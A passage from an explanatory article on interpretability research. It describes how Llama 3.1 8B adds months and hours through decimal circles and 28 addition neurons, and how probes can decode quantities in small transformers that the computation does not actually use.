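*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested that guess in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about months, weekdays and hours on a 24-hour clock, along with plain additions such as "6+8=". It found a different mechanism, in which the model first adds six and August as ordinary numbers, 6 + 8 = 14, and only later turns 14 into February.

The model's mistakes were an early clue that it was not only rotating around a circle. It was right every time when the answer fell within the same year, as with three months after June, but its accuracy fell to 55% when the count had to pass December. For hours, the figures were 100% and 61%. On a circle, four months after November is the same rotation as four months after January, so a model that only rotated should do equally well on both. The model could still have rotated and then failed at a later step,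 so the researchers also needed to look inside it.

For each task, Feucht and colleagues trained DAS subspaces at the last token of the prompt for three variables: the starting month (or day, or hour), the number of steps to add, and the result. Suppose the base prompt asks for two months after April and the source prompt asks for six months after October. Patching the starting month should give December, two months after October. Patching the number of steps should give October, six months after April. Patching the result should give April, the answer to the source prompt.

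Here are the scores on test pairs for the best subspaces around the MLP of layer 18, in percent:

| Task | Starting value, before the MLP | Steps to add, before the MLP | Result, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4 | 97.5 | 85.2 |
| Weekdays | 98.7 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Hours | 94.0 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Plain addition | 61.7 | 63.8 | 96.6 |

The subspaces had 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for the other tasks, out of 4,096. After the MLP, the score for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, which suggests that the MLP combines the two inputs into a result. The inputs to plain addition were harder to separate, so the evidence that the MLP combines them is weaker.

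**Where the circle is.** Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the month's token in every layer they examined. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the result until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had begun to produce the result. But they searched only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a circle that later layers use but that accounts for little variance. Their failure to find one earlier is therefore only weak evidence against rotation.

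**Swapping sums between tasks.** The decisive experiment used the fact that rotation loses information that ordinary addition keeps. On a circle of 12 months, 3 and 15 are the same point, so a model that rotates loses the difference between them.

Feucht and colleagues patched the result from month questions into plain additions, using the subspaces for both tasks together. If layer 18 holds a number, patching from "six months after August" should make the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them produced different numbers. The patch never made the model more likely to name a month.

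The reverse patch also worked. With the result of "6+8=" patched into a month question, the model tended to answer February, with accuracy similar to its normal accuracy on months. Across months, weekdays and hours, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time.

These results are hard to attribute to DAS training, because Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace within one task and so never rewarded a subspace for turning August into 14. The patch also helps explain the model's errors. When the model got a month question wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch still revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly but then failed to convert a large sum into a month.

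The results for weekdays were less tidy, perhaps because people don't agree on which day comes first. Patching worked best if Monday counted as 5, while in a later steering experiment Saturday had to count as 0. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The two numberings may be compatible, since Saturday is 10 if Monday is 5, and the model's code for weekdays hardly distinguishes 10 from 0.

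### Circles with other periods

That code consists of circles too, but their periods fit the decimal system. On a circle of period $T$, the number $n$ has the angle $2\pi n/T$, so numbers with the same remainder after division by $T$ share a point. Earlier researchers had found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in the way language models represent numbers. A few remainders show how these differ from a circle of months:

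| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 12 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 14 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 2 |

On the circle of months, 14 coincides with 2. On the decimal circles with periods below 20, it coincides with 4. Short periods separate neighbouring numbers. The numbers 14 and 15 are opposite each other on the circle of period 2, but only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100.

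Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the sine and cosine of these angles from the model's state after plain additions. They then used the same probes to steer the other tasks. Let $r$ be the current distance from the centre of a circle, $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{c}$ the sine and cosine readings of the probes, and $n'$ the sum they wanted the model to have. They changed the state to

$$h' = h + (\alpha r \sin\theta' - \hat{s})\,\hat{w}_{\sin} + (\alpha r \cos\theta' - \hat{c})\,\hat{w}_{\cos}, \qquad \theta' = \frac{2\pi n'}{T},$$

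where $\hat{w}_{\sin}$ and $\hat{w}_{\cos}$ are the probe directions, scaled to length 1. The normal sum for "four months after March" is 7. Steering it to 6 moves the state on the period-10 circle from 252 to 216 degrees, and the model should answer June instead of July.

The answers followed the targets well in all four tasks when averaged over prompts. But Feucht and colleagues used a scaling factor $\alpha$ of 10, so they were steering toward a point about ten times as far from the centre as the model's own state. They take the need for such strong steering as a sign that these features may not fully override later computation. The results also varied a lot between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

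The experiment still supports the decimal code, because the probes were not trained on months and a large disturbance alone would be unlikely to produce the month that matches the target. It is weaker evidence about what happens in normal use than the patching is, because patching inserted values that the model had produced.

### The 28 addition neurons

The next step was to find the neurons in layer 18 that write the sum. Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies within the DAS subspace $R$ for the result,

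$$\omega_j = \frac{\|R^{\top} w_j\|}{\|w_j\|},$$

and kept those above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. For plain addition this gave 28 of the MLP's 14,336 neurons. The neurons that passed the same threshold for months, weekdays and hours were all among those 28, with one exception.

They then intervened on the 28 at the MLP of layer 18, leaving the attention heads and the other layers alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, with month, weekday and hour questions limited to one cycle (for example, up to 12 months):

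| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Plain addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons account for most of this MLP's contribution to the tasks. Keeping only these neurons introduces errors in plain addition, mostly on large numbers, so the threshold probably excluded some neurons with long periods. Accuracy is still well above chance when the 28 are set to zero, so other parts of the model must supply some of the answer.

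Flipping the sign of the neurons does more damage than zeroing them, possibly because it sends contradictory signals to later layers. If every neuron that writes to a circle reverses its sign, their combined contribution points in the opposite direction. For a sum of 14, the period-10 circle would then indicate a number ending in 9, while the period-20 circle would indicate 4.

The neurons also affect accuracy on differently worded questions, though less consistently. In a version of the hours task about the time of a flight, accuracy was 39.5% normally, 23.0% with the 28 neurons set to zero, and 20.3% with only those 28 kept. For that wording, the 28 neurons were not enough to replace the whole MLP.

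### How the neurons produce the sum

The neurons fall into groups by period. A neuron in the period-5 group is active for every fifth sum, and its output vector lies mostly in the plane of the period-5 circle. Each neuron can write in only one fixed direction, as in GPT-2's MLP 10, so it takes several neurons together to point to every position on a circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the activations in each group scale the output vectors so that their total points towards 22 on that group's circle, which is position 2 on the period-5 and period-10 circles.

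A neuron has to combine both inputs to be active for the right sums. Each activation in Llama's MLPs is the product of two factors, a gate and a second number. In 17 of the 28 neurons, the two factors respond mainly to different inputs on the hours task. In neuron 8887, the gate is active when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the other factor is active when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, in which case the sum is also one more than a multiple of five.

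Two neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues set only these two to zero, probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. This is expected if the period-2 code is used to separate adjacent numbers.

Feucht and colleagues don't explain how later layers turn 14 into February, and they studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. The circle of months may still have a role at the start and end of the computation. A head may read the starting month from the circle at the month's own token, and a circle reappears at the last token once the answer is nearly ready. Wurgaft and colleagues' manifold steering acted on this later circle, after layer 28, so it couldn't show whether the model had reached the answer by rotation. The evidence from layer 18 suggests that the model didn't use rotation for these questions.

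### Decodable quantities that a route doesn't carry

In the month questions, the visible circle was mostly in the wrong place to explain the addition. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) describes a harder case, where the expected quantities appear at a plausible position and in a plausible order.

They trained small transformers with 10 layers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$ (counted from the right, starting at 0), the answer is

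$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For $N = 180$, $B = 7$ and $D = 1$, one calculates $7^1 = 7$, divides 180 by 7 to get about 25.7, rounds down to 25, and takes the remainder after dividing by 7 again, which is 4. This is the middle digit of 345, which is 180 written in base 7. Three networks with different random seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that they hadn't seen in training.

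The formula suggests a mechanism with several stages, so Darade and Thorat looked for its intermediate results. They trained linear probes at every token position and layer. The best readings for the first three quantities came from the position of the digit $D$, which comes after $N$ and $B$ in the prompt and can therefore receive information from both:

| Quantity | Best position | Layer | $R^2$ of the probe | $R^2$ from $N$, $B$ and $D$ directly |
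|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | digit $D$ | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | digit $D$ | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$, rounded down | digit $D$ | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | output | 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The last column is a baseline from a linear regression on the three raw numbers, and it shows that a simple correlation with the inputs can't account for the probes' success. The power appears first, then the quotients, and the answer appears late at the output. Taken alone, these results suggest that the network computes the formula step by step.

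A check on untrained networks weakens that conclusion. The same probes could already read the intermediate quantities fairly well from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Darade and Thorat measured the share of the remaining gap that training closed,

$$\text{gain} = \frac{R^2_{\text{trained}} - R^2_{\text{untrained}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{untrained}}}.$$

The gain is the fraction of the gap between the starting $R^2$ and 1 that is closed, so a rise from 0.90 to 0.93 is a gain of 30%. Training closed 98% of the gap for $B^D$ at layer 0, but never more than about 33% for the quotients at the position of $D$. Much of how well a linear probe could read the quotients came from the architecture and the way the inputs vary. Random weights mix the inputs in many nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can often reconstruct a target from such a mixture.

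**Blocking the route.** To find where the output positions get information about the digit $D$, Darade and Thorat blocked attention from those positions to $D$ at selected layers. Blocking layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking layers 2 to 9 lowered it only to 91%. When they also blocked layer 1, it fell to 35%. The output therefore depends mostly on the state after layer 0, which attention in layer 1 reads.

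The ablation showed when the route matters but did not identify what it carries. The quotients are a less likely candidate given this timing, because they were easiest to decode after layer 2. The timing fits $B^D$ very well, which probes could decode almost perfectly after layer 0.

**Changing one input at a time.** To find out, they replaced what the output positions read from the digit $D$ with what the same position holds on another prompt, the donor. They did this at every layer and left everything else on the original prompt. Each donor differed in just one of the three inputs and had a different answer:

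| Donor differs in | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

In the same example, a donor with $N = 170$ has a quotient of about 24.3 and an answer of 3. If the output used the quotient from this route, the patch should change the answer from 4 to 3, but the networks kept the original answer every time. Donors with a different base, which also change $B^D$ (except when $D$ is 0), had no effect either. Only changing the digit position made a difference.

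The output seems to use only $D$ from this position. The route could instead carry a quotient that is overridden by a second source with a different value, but the override would have to happen every time for $N$ and $B$ and almost never for $D$, which is a more complicated explanation. A separate search for a small circuit also supports this reading. It found mostly separate routes from $N$, $B$ and $D$ to the output, and the networks still got 93.4% of answers right with about a fifth of the candidate connections.

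Darade and Thorat limit their claim to the routes they tested. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, and the network might still compute something like the formula there. They also suggest why the quotients become easier to read at the digit $D$ during training, even if no later computation depends on them. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every position, so a transformation learned for the output may produce related quantities elsewhere as a by-product.

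### How the neuron and geometric evidence fit together

In both studies of arithmetic, the test that changed the conclusion used pairs of prompts for which the rival mechanisms would produce different results. More ordinary tests would not have distinguished them. If Feucht and colleagues had patched only between month questions, the model would have answered February whether layer 18 held a position on a circle or the number 14. If Darade and Thorat had used only donors that differ in $D$, the result would have been consistent with a route that carries the digit position, the power or the quotient, because all three change with $D$.

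| Case | Visible structure | Test that changed its interpretation | What it ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | transistors that one game needs, components that follow known signals | comparison with the chip's design | transistors specialised for a game |
| Months in Llama | a circle of months | patching the result into plain additions | a result that layer 18 stores only as a month |
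| Base digits | decodable powers and quotients | donors that differ in one input | an output that relies on those quantities from the digit $D$ |

The microprocessor study used both lesions and component analysis, but neither helped to interpret the other. We can't identify which transistors form an adder from knowing that a component follows the clock, or work out which components matter from a list of the transistors required to run Donkey Kong.

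In Llama, the two kinds of evidence did constrain each other. The DAS subspace narrowed 14,336 neurons to 28, and the decimal circles gave their activity a meaning that a description from top examples would probably have missed. For example, a neuron's response to both 06:00 and 16:00 makes sense once one sees that it belongs to a circle of period 10. The neurons in turn showed how the model produces the sum, which patching a subspace can't do. Zeroing the two parity neurons also confirmed a specific prediction based on the geometry.

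This agreement isn't fully independent. Feucht and colleagues chose the 28 neurons because the neurons write to a subspace trained to carry the sum. The decimal probes overlap with that subspace, so many of the neurons were bound to write to the decimal circles. The ablations and the periodic activations are better evidence, because the selection used only the neurons' output vectors and didn't require either result.

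One could run a similar check on the arc of years in GPT-2. Each important neuron in MLP 10 has an input vector that determines which directions of the residual stream affect its activation. The check would measure how much these neurons' activations change when only the two plotted coordinates move from their position for 32 to their position for 60. If the activations hardly change, the neurons get the start year from somewhere other than the arc. If they change as they would on a real prompt with the start year 60, the arc supplies the input the neurons use, and their maps show how that input becomes a cutoff.
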